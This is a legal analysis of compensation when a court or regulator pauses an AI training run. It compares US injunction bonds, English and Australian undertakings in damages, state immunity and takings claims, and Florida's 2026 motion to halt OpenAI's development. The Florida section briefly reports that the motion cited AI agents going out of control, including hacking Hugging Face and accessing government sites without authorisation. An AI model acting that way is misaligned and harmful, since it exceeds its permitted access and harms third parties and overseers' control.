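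In the same month another judge considered a claim by a tool seller whose Amazon account had been frozen for 110 days. According to Donoghue's blog, Chicago IP Litigation, the seller asked for $94,058.78, again on a $10,000 bond. The judge agreed that the restraint had been wrongful but refused to award damages for the time being, because the seller's accountant had deducted broad categories of cost based on unspecified "internal records" and nobody had explained the figures in the screenshots from Amazon. The judge gave the seller two weeks to submit better evidence. Even with that evidence, the seller would normally have recovered no more than the $10,000 bond, about a ninth of the claim.

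A developer with a good claim could at least enforce it easily. Under Rule 65.1, it can collect directly from the surety by filing a motion in the existing case instead of a new lawsuit. Droney notes that the money is available even if the requester is insolvent, which in effect puts the developer ahead of the requester's other creditors. A pause law could also add a check on the sureties. For example, the U.S. Court of International Trade, under its *Rule 65.1. Proceedings Against a Security Provider*, normally accepts only corporate sureties with a Treasury certificate.

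### The cap and its effects

The limit on recovery grew out of an old principle that a court cannot award damages for an injunction if it required no bond. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Russell v. Farley* (1881), with an exception for adjusting the legal costs. In *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983), which Crouch quotes, the Court repeated that a party injured by an erroneous injunction "has no action for damages in the absence of a bond". The bond therefore creates the claim as well as securing it, and appeals courts have concluded that the claim can be no larger than the bond. *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc*, a 1976 appeal, recognised that a party could still recover without a bond by suing for malicious prosecution or by claiming back a benefit that the applicant unjustly gained.

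Posner gave two main reasons for the cap in the prison case. The first was that each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. He thought it would be odd if a defendant who could not recover legal fees could recover potentially enormous losses from an injunction. This reason is weak in England and much of Europe, where courts make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. The second reason, which applies anywhere, was that with a cap, the applicant knows the most it can lose and can drop the case if that amount is too high.

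In the running example, suppose the judge sets a $200 million bond and the pause proves unfounded. The developer recovers $200 million and bears the other $400 million of its loss, a retained share of two-thirds. Assuming a 90% chance that the pause is unfounded and that the bond pays after every such pause, capping recovery at the bond amount cuts the requester's expected payment from $540 million to $180 million. Honest requests become more affordable, but remain far beyond the means of most charities.

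The cap also limits how much a dishonest requester can lose. A rival that stood to gain $250 million from delaying the developer by 45 days would still profit if it forfeited the whole $200 million bond. Courts can lift the cap for bad faith, but the Amazon sellers' failure shows how hard bad faith is to prove. A $600 million bond would remove the rival's profit but exclude almost every requester that was not a large company. Because no single amount can deter wealthy rivals without excluding poor organisations, a pause law that relied on bonds would probably have to set different amounts for competitors and for requesters with nothing to gain from the delay.

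### Setting the amount within hours

A judge asked to stop a training run immediately will know little about what the pause will cost or how long it will last. In the prison case, the first judge's $5,000 bond was reasonable for a one-week order, but the order that replaced it lasted for months and the amount never changed. The same mistake could easily happen with a training pause. If the $600 million loss builds up evenly over 45 days, a judge who expected a 15-day review would set the bond at $200 million. If the review took the full 45 days, the bond would fall $400 million short of the developer's loss, even though the judge had estimated the daily loss correctly.

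Judges cannot raise a bond afterwards to cover losses it left out. Takeda, which sold a gout drug, asked a Delaware court to stop a competing product in October 2014, four days before its launch. The court granted a restraining order and set a $13 million bond, noting that this did not yet include what the competitors might lose by no longer being first to market with a cheaper version. The competitors later sought more than the bond covered. In *Takeda Pharmaceuticals, U.S.A., Inc. v. West-Ward Pharmaceutical Corporation* (2018), the District of Delaware refused to treat that note as leaving the amount open. An applicant must know how much it could owe while it can still decide whether to accept that liability.

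The same court had, however, handled its uncertainty well. In November 2014 it concluded that it should not have granted the order, but it kept the order in place during Takeda's appeal and increased the bond by $500,000 for each further day. When the appeal failed in January 2015, the bond had reached $46 million. The court eventually put the competitors' lost profits at $31.9 million, which the bond fully covered.

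A rising bond would suit a training pause. The judge could require $40 million for the first three days and about $13.3 million for each day after that, for a total of $600 million by day 45. The judge would not need to predict the length of the review, and the requester could decide each day whether to continue as new results came in. The developer would have time to document its daily loss, and the judge could correct the rate for future days if the first estimate was wrong. If the requester stopped paying on day 10, its exposure would be about $133 million. But the pause might then end for lack of money before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

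That risk undermines some standard advice to judges. In the logging case, Posner quoted an earlier ruling that judges should err on the high side when setting a bond. An excessive bond does little harm because the other side must still prove its loss, but the other side cannot recover any loss above the bond. The advice makes sense when the applicant is solvent and is protecting its own business. If a safety organisation gives up the pause because it cannot afford the bond, the public bears the danger. If the training has a 10% chance of causing $60 billion in harm, abandoning the pause carries an expected loss of $6 billion, 15 times the $400 million that a $200 million bond would leave uncompensated. Setting the bond too high is the worse mistake for dangers on that scale, unless someone other than the requester can put up the money.

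## Undertakings in damages in England and Australia

English and Australian courts usually require an undertaking in damages where an American court would require a bond. The applicant promises to pay the damages, normally without a limit, because no amount is fixed at the start. If the safety organisation in the running example obtained its 45-day pause from a court in London, it could owe the developer the full $600 million, three times what it would owe on a $200 million American bond. But it might not have to put up any money when it applied.

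### How the promise works

In the usual English undertaking, the applicant promises to obey any order the court makes if the court "later finds that this Order has caused loss" and decides that the other side should be compensated. The High Court's *Sandoz AG & Ors v Bayer Intellectual Property GmbH & Ors* (2025) sets out how this works. The applicant makes the promise to the court, not to its opponent, so breaking it is contempt of court rather than breach of contract. At a later hearing, called an inquiry as to damages, a judge asks whether the order caused loss and whether the applicant should pay for it.

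A judge may refuse to enforce the applicant's undertaking, but a court that enforces it has no discretion over how to measure the loss. The court assesses the loss much as if the applicant had signed a contract not to prevent the defendant from doing what the order prohibited. Contract law's rules exclude losses that are too remote, although judges can adjust those rules because no contract exists.

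In a patent case, the applicant usually has to pay if it loses at trial. A confirmation review does not settle legal rights as a trial does, so a pause law that only copied the English wording would leave each judge to choose between an outcome test and a reasonableness test.

### The undertaking in the test for an injunction

English judges consider the undertaking when they decide whether to grant an injunction. The leading case, American Cyanamid v Ethicon (1975), concerned dissolving surgical stitches. Cyanamid had a patent on an artificial stitch and about 15% of the British market. Ethicon, which had 80%, was about to launch a similar product. The Court of Appeal refused to stop the launch because the written evidence did not show that Ethicon would probably infringe the patent.

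The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the injunction. Lord Diplock rejected any rule that an applicant must show a better than 50% chance of winning, since the evidence at that stage is incomplete and nobody has cross-examined the witnesses. He set out a series of steps instead:

1. The judge checks that there is a serious question to be tried, meaning that the claim is not frivolous.
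2. If damages after a trial would adequately compensate the applicant, and the defendant could pay them, the judge should normally refuse the injunction.
3. If they would not, the judge asks whether the undertaking would adequately compensate the defendant, and whether the applicant could afford to honour it. If so, the defendant's possible loss is no reason to refuse.
4. If either remedy is doubtful, the judge weighs the harm to each side that money could not repair, which lawyers call the balance of convenience. If the other factors are evenly balanced, it is prudent to preserve the status quo.

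Judges still use these steps. 4-5 Gray's Inn Square describes a judge applying them in March 2025, when AstraZeneca tried to stop Glenmark from launching a product. Glenmark had held the product back until the hearing in return for an undertaking from AstraZeneca. A developer might likewise agree to stop training for a few days without an order if the requester promised to cover the loss.

A 10% chance of danger would fail a test that required 50%, but it could easily raise a serious question to be tried if a statute gave the safety organisation a right to sue. Damages could not make up for a catastrophe, so the judge would then consider the developer's position. Unlike a large company, a charity could not honour a promise to pay $600 million, but its application would not automatically fail, because the judge would then weigh the balance of convenience.

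Diplock also thought that postponing a new activity does less harm than interrupting an established one. This makes it easier to justify delaying a training run than interrupting one, although the most specific evidence of danger may emerge only once training has begun.

### Fortification

An undertaking in damages is worth little if the applicant cannot pay. The court can therefore order fortification, which is security for the undertaking, such as cash paid into court or a bank guarantee. This security resembles a bond, but it does not limit what the applicant may owe.

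Energy Venture Partners v Malabu Oil and Gas is the main authority on fortification, which means requiring security for an undertaking in damages. According to *Court of Appeal sets down the test for fortification of a cross-undertaking* (2014), from Brick Court Chambers, it was the first case in which an appeal court considered the test. Elliott (2014), in *Injunctions*, summarises the test as three conditions. The court must be able to make an intelligent estimate of the likely loss, the risk of loss must be high enough to justify security, and the injunction must have caused the loss or be likely to cause it.

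The party asking for fortification need only show a good arguable case that it will suffer loss. According to Estates Gazette, the court thought that requiring proof on the balance of probabilities would encourage wasteful side disputes. The lower standard would help a developer that had one day to estimate the cost of a pause. The developer could show its chip rental contracts and payroll at once, and leave the harder question of lost revenue to the inquiry.

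In Alta Trading v Bosworth, however, the court held that a party must ask for fortification while the injunction is still in force (reported in LexisNexis' *Cross‑undertaking damages*, 2025). A developer that waited until the review had cleared its model would be too late.

### Servier and Apotex

The long dispute between Servier and Apotex shows how an English court calculates the compensation due under an undertaking. Servier sold perindopril, a blood pressure drug. Apotex launched a generic version in Britain on 28 July 2006 and sold more than £4.1 million of it within a week, according to IPKat's *Servier v Apotex* (2011). On 3 August a judge granted an injunction stopping the sales, and Servier gave the usual undertaking. Just over 11 months later, in July 2007, the trial judge held that Servier's patent was invalid, ended the injunction and ordered an inquiry.

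The inquiry had to estimate the profits Apotex would have made, which depended on whether other generic companies would have entered the market and how Servier would have responded to them. NIPC Law's *Interim Injunctions* (2008) describes the judge's method. Apotex first had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had a real rather than fanciful chance of making a profit. The judge then put a value on that chance. Apotex claimed £27 million and received £17.5 million, or about 65%, according to a statement Servier made at the time.

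English courts tend to resolve uncertainty in favour of the party they stopped. In a later case between AstraZeneca and KRKA, a judge heard 16 medicine managers describe their campaigns to switch patients to another drug. He cut the claim by 20% because he suspected such managers exaggerate their success, but still awarded £27 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in 2015. Gowling WLG reports that the court endorsed a "liberal assessment" of damages because the applicant had obtained its order after only a limited look at the merits. A requester that stopped a training run on preliminary evidence could expect damages to be assessed in a similar way.

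Apotex also nearly lost the £17.5 million because it would have made the tablets in Canada, where they would have infringed a different Servier patent. In 2011 a judge ordered it to repay the money with interest, on the principle that nobody should recover damages based on their own illegal act. The Court of Appeal disagreed, as did the Supreme Court in 2014, for different reasons. According to 8 New Square, the barristers' chambers, Lord Sumption confined the defence to acts that are criminal or close to criminal.

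AI developers could face the same argument if they had trained models on copyrighted books without permission. On Lord Sumption's reasoning, an ordinary civil infringement probably would not bar a claim, but a training run that broke a criminal limit on computing power probably would.

### Commonwealth of Australia v Sanofi

In Australia, a claim for A$325 million failed because the claimant could not prove what another company would have done without the injunction.

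Sanofi held the Australian patent on clopidogrel, a drug for people at risk of heart attack or stroke. The drug earned Sanofi more than US$1 billion a year worldwide. In August 2007 Apotex applied to have the patent revoked while it prepared to launch a generic version. On 25 September 2007 a judge, Roger Gyles, granted an injunction stopping the launch until the trial. Sanofi promised to compensate "any person whether or not a party" whom the injunction adversely affected. It also had to provide A$40 million in security for any compensation due to Apotex.

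Sanofi won the trial in August 2008, and Gyles replaced the temporary injunction with a final one. In 2009 an appeal court overturned his decision and revoked the patent. Apotex settled its own claim on the undertaking in 2014.

The Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, made a separate claim. It subsidises medicines through the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, and under the law at the time, the listing of a first generic version cut the price of every version by 12.5%. The government argued that without the injunction Apotex would have listed its product on 1 April 2008, and that it had therefore paid unnecessarily high subsidies for years.

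Most of the claim failed solely because of when the loss arose. The High Court of Australia's *Commonwealth of Australia v Sanofi* (2024) explains that the undertaking covered only the effects of the temporary injunction. About A$314 million of the loss arose after the final injunction had replaced it, and the later reversal on appeal did not bring that loss within the undertaking. That left about A$11 million, or 3% of the claim.

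To recover even that, the government had to prove that Apotex would probably have started selling before the trial. That was risky, because Apotex would have owed Sanofi damages if the patent had turned out to be valid. The decision was up to Barry Sherman, who controlled the Apotex group. In February 2007 he had written that Apotex would launch if Sanofi did not get an injunction, and Apotex's barrister told Gyles the same in September.

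That month Apotex missed a deadline, which delayed the earliest listing from December to April. Gyles then set the trial for 28 April 2008, four weeks after the new listing date, and he had to give judgment before he retired in August. Sherman could now wait a few months and find out whether the patent was valid.

Apotex had a financial reason to wait. Its Australian manager had estimated a gain of at most A$20 million in the first year. In July 2008 he put the possible damages at A$166 million, and a later estimate exceeded A$650 million. One executive wrote that the best outcome might be to win the trial but leave the injunction in place during the appeal, so that Apotex could collect damages from Sanofi without risking "potentially ruinous damages" itself.

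The government did not call Sherman as a witness, and Apotex had blacked out many of the important emails because they contained legal advice. The trial judge was not persuaded that Sherman would have gone ahead. An appeal court agreed, and in December 2024 the High Court dismissed the government's final appeal by three votes to two.

The government had argued that it needed to show only a plausible case, and that Sanofi should then have to prove that Apotex would not have launched. The majority rejected a fixed rule of this kind. It accepted that the burden of producing evidence might shift if the defendant's wrongdoing had made proof difficult, or if only the defendant could supply the evidence, but found that neither was true here. The majority also stressed its reluctance to reopen factual findings on which two lower courts had agreed.

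Both dissenting judges thought the evidence clearly showed that Apotex would have launched. Justice Jagot observed that businesses plan ahead and review their decisions, and that this does not make the decisions tentative. Justice Beech-Jones thought that Apotex could hardly have abandoned a plan it had just announced to a judge. Pearce IP notes that both judges objected to Sanofi's change of position. Sanofi had obtained the injunction by arguing that Apotex was about to launch, then avoided payment by arguing that Apotex might not have launched.

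The dissenters' point about inconsistency seems right for training pauses. If a requester persuades a court to stop a run because the developer is about to continue it, the requester should not be free to argue later that the developer would have stopped anyway. A pause law could require courts to presume that the run would have continued as planned unless the requester proves otherwise.

### What a developer would have to prove

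Without such a presumption, the developer would have to show that it would have continued the run, finished it and made money from the model. Each step could be uncertain. The run might have failed for technical reasons, or the chief executive might have postponed the release after seeing the same test results that alarmed the safety organisation. The developer should keep dated training schedules, budgets and records of release decisions, and be ready to call the person who makes those decisions as a witness. If it withholds its internal discussions because they contain legal advice, the court may find the remaining evidence insufficient.

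The award can depend as much on the court's method of proof as on the evidence. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the developer would have released the model on time, and its $600 million loss depended entirely on that release. A court that valued the chance, as in the Servier case, might award $240 million, while a court that asked whether the release was more likely than not would award nothing. If the chance were 60%, the first court would award $360 million and the second $600 million. The Sanofi case does not settle which method Australian courts should use, because nobody argued that the government had lost a chance.

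The undertaking must also cover the whole pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order could lead to a 90-day final order. If Congress attached an undertaking only to the provisional order, then under the reasoning in the Sanofi case, the undertaking would not cover the final order, even if a court later overturned that order. At $13.3 million a day, the developer could claim $600 million for the first 45 days but none of the $1.2 billion it lost over the next 90.

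### Claims by customers, investors and suppliers

The Australian government lost on the evidence, but the majority accepted that third parties can claim and rejected Sanofi's argument that a government cannot be a person "adversely affected" by an injunction. Under the Australian approach, a court will usually award compensation if the loss flows directly from the injunction and was reasonably foreseeable.

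A cloud company that rented chips to the paused developer could have a good claim under that wording. If the developer could cancel the rental during the pause, the cloud company would lose the income. If the developer had to keep paying, the developer would bear the loss, and the court would have to make sure that the requester did not pay for the same idle chips twice. Investors would have a weaker claim, because a fall in the value of their shares would largely reflect the developer's own loss. Business customers might have paid for older or more expensive models while they waited. There could be thousands of these customers, and a requester could not estimate their losses in advance.

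English courts read the promise more narrowly. In a 2006 case discussed in the High Court's Sandoz judgment, SmithKline Beecham had promised to compensate certain companies in the Apotex group. Two Canadian companies in the same group also lost money but recovered nothing because the promise did not name them.

A pause law should probably follow the English approach and list who can claim. The Australian wording treats outsiders more fairly, but it could turn a $600 million risk into one that no requester could calculate or insure. Suppliers might be worth including on the list, since their losses are relatively easy to document.

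### Rich and poor requesters

An uncapped undertaking deters rich competitors better than a capped bond. The rival that gained $250 million from the delay could forfeit a $200 million bond and still profit. If it had given an undertaking and owed the full $600 million, it would be $350 million worse off.

Some rivals would gain more from a pause than they would owe in compensation. In the Sandoz case, injunctions kept Sandoz's generic version of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner sold by Bayer, off the British market for 45 days in 2024, until the courts found Bayer's patent invalid. Sandoz put its lost profits at about £3.9 million, but it asked for the extra profits that Bayer had made during those weeks. Sandoz alleged that Bayer had known these would far exceed any compensation it might owe. The judge struck out the claim because Bayer had promised only to compensate for loss. In a later ruling,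 reported in Solicitors Journal's *Sandoz v Bayer*, he also refused to let Sandoz use Bayer's alleged wrongdoing to argue for a more generous assessment.

According to Comparative Patent Remedies (2025), most courts let the applicant keep any profit beyond the compensation it owes. A rival that gained $1 billion from a pause that cost the developer $600 million could therefore pay the $600 million and keep $400 million. Making the rival surrender its whole gain would be a stronger deterrent, but the developer may not be the right person to receive the surplus. An English judge observed in 2009 that other competitors, or customers who had overpaid, might deserve it more. A pause law could avoid that problem by making the rival pay a fine to the state.

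A requester with little money could give an undertaking without fortification because it requires no premium or collateral, whereas a $200 million bond would require both before the pause began. But honouring the undertaking could ruin the requester, which could not know in advance the most it might lose. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ordered a claimant to pay more than $70 million for the effects of a worldwide freezing injunction, according to Clyde & Co's *Court Of Appeal Orders Claimant To Pay Over US$ 70 Million Damages* (2017). That sum would be ten years' revenue for an organisation that took in $7 million a year, and the developer's $600 million claim would be more than eight times as large.

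Such a promise would be worth little to the developer, since a year of the organisation's revenue would cover just over 1% of the developer's loss. The threat of bankruptcy would mainly deter careful organisations with staff and reserves to protect, and a rival could get around it by setting up a shell company with no assets to make the request. A court could order fortification, but requiring $200 million of it would exclude an honest charity as effectively as a $200 million bond would.

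As with bonds, the law should treat the two kinds of requester differently. Competitors, and organisations they fund, should give an unlimited undertaking with fortification. Requesters with nothing to gain from the delay should be able to cap their undertaking at an amount they can afford. If the cap were $1 million and the loss $600 million, the developer would bear the other $599 million unless someone else covered it.

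## Public authorities that obtain a halt: when they pay and when they do not

A public authority can usually ask a court to stop something without giving the security or promise that a private applicant must give. If a regulator had gone to a British or US federal court for the 45-day pause in the running example, the developer would probably have borne the whole $600 million. Florida may be an exception, because its highest court has held a city fully liable for a mistaken injunction. Since September 2026, Florida's attorney general has been asking a Florida judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models.

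By default, the state owes nothing under English law for loss it causes while acting lawfully under a statute. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013) gives examples ranging from Victorian railways to the police closing a street after an incident. A shop on that street loses trade even if the incident turns out not to be serious. The shopkeeper could claim damages for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof of malice, or for a breach of human rights. An honest mistake is not malicious and does not necessarily breach human rights.

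### The price order against Hoffmann-La Roche

In 1973, after a report by the Monopolies Commission, the British government set maximum prices for tranquillisers made by Hoffmann-La Roche. The company argued that the commission had treated it unfairly, which would make the price order invalid, and threatened to charge more. The government applied for an injunction to hold prices down until the trial but would not give an undertaking in damages, a promise to pay the company for its losses if the injunction proved unjustified. In *F Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1975), the House of Lords allowed the injunction without the undertaking, with one judge dissenting.

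The judges agreed that the government should normally give the undertaking when it sues over its own property or contracts, as any private owner would. Law enforcement was different, Lord Diplock reasoned, because the government owes the public a duty to seek an injunction when Parliament has made that the only way to enforce a law. He added that taxpayers, who were not parties to the case, would have to pay any award.

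Lord Cross thought only exceptional circumstances could justify an undertaking when a company attacked the law itself, as Hoffmann-La Roche did. He accepted that an undertaking might be fair if a company said that the law was valid but did not prohibit what it was doing. A developer whose model proves harmless is closer to the second case, because it can accept the regulator's power to pause dangerous runs and dispute only whether its own run was dangerous.

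Lord Wilberforce dissented because the government stood to profit from the injunction. Its National Health Service bought the drugs, so if the price order proved invalid, the state would have used the injunction to underpay its supplier and kept the savings. He was also uneasy about English law's general refusal to compensate people for invalid official acts. His objection to the government profiting would apply with some force to a government that paused a private developer while running a competing AI programme, or that used a pause to help a national champion catch up.

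### Barclays and the frozen accounts

The Sinaloa Gold case extended the government's protection against compensation claims to cover bystanders' losses. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, obtained an order freezing the assets of a company it accused of promoting shares unlawfully. The company had six accounts at Barclays. The order stated that the FSA gave no undertaking in damages, but also committed it to pay the costs and losses of third parties such as Barclays. The FSA asked the court to remove the promise to cover losses, and Barclays objected. The first judge sided with Barclays, but the Court of Appeal and then all five Supreme Court judges sided with the FSA.

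Lord Mance, who wrote the judgment, thought a private claimant should back its own interests with its own money, since it chooses whether to sue. A regulator acts for the public, often because it has a duty to, and has only the resources the state gives it for that work. Losing an injunction does not prove that the regulator did anything wrong by asking for it. He saw a choice between accepting that fear of liability might deter public authorities and expecting them to risk public funds whenever they go to court. The judges in the earlier case had chosen the first option, and Barclays did not ask the court to overrule their decision.

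Mance did reject the argument, accepted by some judges, that an authority should be excused from giving an undertaking because its case looks strong. He reasoned that an undertaking exists to cover the possibility that the case is wrong. If the risk of having to pay is remote, the promise should not deter the authority. That risk is substantial for a training pause ordered on a 10% chance of danger, so the deterrence argument is much stronger there than in the cases where judges relied on it.

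The rule has exceptions. In a case about unpaid value added tax, a judge required the customs authority to give an undertaking because it was trying to stop the sale of a whole business at an independent valuation. In another, the Attorney General was recovering property for a charity, and the judge required an undertaking backed by the charity's own funds. Mance expected anyone who feared a loss to explain it and ask for an undertaking as a condition of continuing the order. He wrote that judges should remember an innocent party may go uncompensated without an undertaking.

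A developer could therefore use its chip rental contracts to ask a British court for protection against its losses. A $600 million loss would make a refusal look harsher, but Mance thought that kind of exposure would inhibit a regulator. The court might prefer to protect only specific expenses. The FSA's promise to pay Barclays' costs of complying with the freezing order stayed in place. Mance considered those costs much less of a threat to the regulator's budget than open-ended losses. By the same logic, a data centre company could recover what it spent finding out which chips a pause order covered, but not the rent it lost while they sat idle.

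Mance also pointed out that the FSA could freeze the assets of firms it had authorised without going to court, and a statute protected it from damages claims for doing so unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. It would have been odd to make the FSA pay only when it had first obtained a judge's approval. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a pause order without going to court. Because no judge would be involved at the start, nobody could make an undertaking a condition of the order. A developer's right to compensation would have to come from the pause law itself, as it does in the British statutes on stop notices, or from the constitution.

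### Temporary bans and the Takings Clause

American federal law reaches nearly the same result differently. Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government from posting a bond, and without a bond there is normally no claim for damages. That leaves the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A regulation that goes far enough can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property.

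The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). From 1981, the planning agency for Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, stopped nearly all building on sensitive land while it worked out how to protect the lake's clear water. Two successive moratoria lasted 32 months in total. The landowners argued that a ban on all economic use of their land was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. The U.S. Supreme Court had adopted such a rule for permanent bans ten years earlier.

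The Court refused, by six votes to three, to extend the rule to temporary bans. Justice Stevens wrote that judges must consider the property as a whole, including its future, because a plot that nobody can build on for 32 months regains its value once the ban ends. He also worried that automatic payment would push officials to rush their planning or give up moratoria. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, counted later restrictions too and put the ban at almost six years. He compared it to a lease that the government had forced on the owners without paying rent.

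The Court left open the possibility of compensation for a temporary ban, to be decided under the flexible test from *Penn Central* (1978). Courts applying that test weigh the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Stevens thought a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A 45-day pause is less than a twentieth as long as the Tahoe bans.

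A developer could reply that a training run does not recover its value as land does, because competitors can overtake a paused model, while nobody else can build on a landowner's plot during a moratorium. Much would then depend on which property the court measured the loss against. A $600 million loss is 0.2% of a hypothetical company worth $300 billion, but 30% of a hypothetical training run worth $2 billion. The developer would argue for the run, but it would still own its chips and checkpoints and could often use the chips for something else. If the pause law was already in force when it invested, it would also have known that regulators could order a pause.

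A confirmation review in the developer's favour would not help a takings claim much. The Takings Clause concerns what the government did to the owner's property, and an order that later proves unnecessary may burden that property no more than a necessary one. A developer relying on the clause would therefore face a different test from the three for a wrongly imposed pause, and would probably lose.

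### The tomato warning

In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected that tomatoes were causing a *Salmonella* outbreak across the United States, and in early June it warned consumers not to eat certain kinds. It lifted the warning in mid-July. Investigators traced the outbreak to peppers from Mexico. By then sales of tomatoes, which spoil quickly, had collapsed.

Growers and packers sued for compensation under the Takings Clause. In *Dimare Fresh v. United States* (2015), the federal appeals court that hears such claims upheld the dismissal of their case. The FDA had given advice but had not ordered anyone to stop selling or destroy a crop, and the growers lost money because customers followed the advice. In the court's view, a warning that does not coerce the owner is not a regulatory taking, however much it damages the market.

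A formal pause order would meet that requirement because it compels the developer to stop. But if an official only announced that a model looked dangerous, and the developer's cloud provider then cut off its access to chips, the developer could lose as much as it would under an order and have no claim against the government. A developer that stopped training after a phone call from the regulator would be in a similar position unless it could show that the call amounted to coercion.

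A law that paid compensation only for formal orders would give a cautious regulator a reason to rely on warnings and private requests. That would be bad for both the public and the developer, because informal pressure has no deadline, statement of reasons or confirmation review. Pause laws should treat a written request to stop as an order if the developer complies with it. It is harder to decide whether public warnings should lead to compensation, because officials need to be free to tell people what they suspect, and a developer that can still train its model has lost less than one that can't.

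### Whether the public should pay

The growers' case illustrates the fairness argument. They had done nothing wrong, their product was safe, and the warning was meant to protect everyone who might have eaten it. The U.S. Supreme Court has held since *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the Takings Clause exists to prevent the government from making a few people bear burdens that, in fairness, the public as a whole should bear. Spread over roughly 130 million American households, the $600 million cost of an unfounded pause would come to less than $5 each. Lord Diplock's worry that taxpayers would bear the cost is weaker here because they are also the people the pause was meant to protect.

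Tomato growers are more sympathetic than AI developers, though, because planting tomatoes creates no risk of catastrophe, while developers choose to train models whose abilities nobody can predict. If the law treats the 10% chance of danger as a risk the developer imposed on others, the cost of checking it looks more like an ordinary business expense. Fairness still seems to require some payment when the alarm had nothing to do with the developer's conduct, for example when a regulator halted a whole class of training runs because of another company's model.

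The main argument against payment is that an agency that had to pay from its own budget would order too few pauses. Lord Mance noted that a regulator that fails to stop an unlawful scheme owes nothing to the people who lose money as a result. If it also owes nothing for stopping a lawful one, it has no financial reason to prefer either mistake. Making it pay only for unnecessary action would give it a financial reason not to act.

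Barclays relied on criticism of the Hoffmann-La Roche decision by Adrian Zuckerman, a scholar of civil procedure. Zuckerman saw an advantage in some deterrence, because an authority that might have to pay will take more care before it interferes with anyone's liberty. That is a reasonable hope for routine enforcement, where more care mostly means checking the file again. It is less reassuring for a 45-day pause, because the evidence the agency lacks may not exist yet, and the agency can avoid all risk of liability by never acting.

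Paying compensation from the national treasury rather than the agency's own budget would remove most of that deterrence. Lord Mance's reasoning, which relied heavily on regulators' limited resources, does not rule out that arrangement, but it does mean that courts should not create it case by case. Only a legislature can set aside the money, decide which unfounded pauses qualify, and find another way to keep the agency careful.

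### Florida's request to stop OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County. He accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, failing to warn users of its dangers, and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised questions of federal law because it referred to a federal statute on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state replied that it was suing only under Florida law. In September the federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

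Uthmeier then moved for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that he asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. His other requests included orders to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop the company from misrepresenting the product's safety, and restrict the chatbot's human-like manner.

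The evidence for the development ban was preliminary, like the evidence a provisional pause would rest on. It consisted largely of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone out of control. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the motion cited the hacking of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), attempted hacks of US government websites, and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The motion also relied on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

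Florida's proposal differs from a provisional pause in other respects. It targets a company's future models instead of one training run, and OpenAI could presumably escape the development ban by adopting suitable guardrails. It also lacks a confirmation review. The lawsuit would go to trial, but a trial about consumer deception and public nuisance might never decide whether any particular model was dangerous. If the ban stopped a run that cost OpenAI $13.3 million a day, as in the running example, and the trial came after 180 days, the loss would be $2.4 billion.

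OpenAI had already stopped some of this work itself. Florida filed its motion during the company's pause in training its most capable models, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). For its first three days, an injunction granted on the day of the motion would have added little to the cost of that pause. In the motion, Florida put more weight on the company's public statements, describing the injunction as one that OpenAI and Altman had themselves endorsed: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." A developer that consented to an order could hardly claim compensation for it later. But calling for regulation of the whole industry is not the same as consenting to an injunction against one company, and OpenAI stressed that difference in its reply to the motion.

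The court does not seem to have acted on the request yet. In mid-November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation and showed no later step in the case. Walker and Lotz do not mention a bond in their account of the motion, and Florida law may not allow the judge to require one.

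### How a Florida city became its own surety

Rule 1.610(b) of Florida's civil procedure rules normally requires a bond for a temporary injunction, much as the federal rule does. When the state, a city or another public body applies, the judge "may require or dispense with a bond", with due regard for the public interest. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Provident Management Corporation v. City of Treasure Island* (2001) decided what happens to the enjoined party's claim when the judge grants the injunction without a bond.

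Provident rented out holiday flats for owners at the Land's End condominium complex. The City of Treasure Island believed that its zoning code banned short-term rentals and asked for a temporary injunction. Provident's lawyer requested a bond because the owners could lose substantial income. The judge granted the injunction without one because he thought that the law did not require a bond from a city, that the city had unlimited resources, and that anyone it harmed could sue. An appeals court later reversed the injunction because the code did not prohibit the rentals, and the trial court then awarded Provident damages.

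The dispute over those damages reached the Supreme Court of Florida twice. The city first argued that without a bond there could be no damages, as is the rule in federal court. In 1998 the court rejected this argument and held that Provident could recover its full loss. The city then relied on section 768.28 of the Florida Statutes, which allows people to sue the state and its subdivisions for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) but limited each claimant to $100,000. An appeals court applied that limit to Provident's damages, but the Supreme Court removed it in 2001.

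The court reasoned that the limit covered torts, and the city owed Provident money because a judge had issued an injunction in error, not because the city had committed a tort. A public body that asks a court for an injunction gives up its immunity and becomes "like any other litigant". If it posts a bond, it owes no more than the bond, but if the judge excuses it from posting one, it acts as its own surety and owes the full amount. The court also pointed to a public health statute that expressly applied the tort limits to mistaken injunctions, which would have been unnecessary if the limits already covered them.

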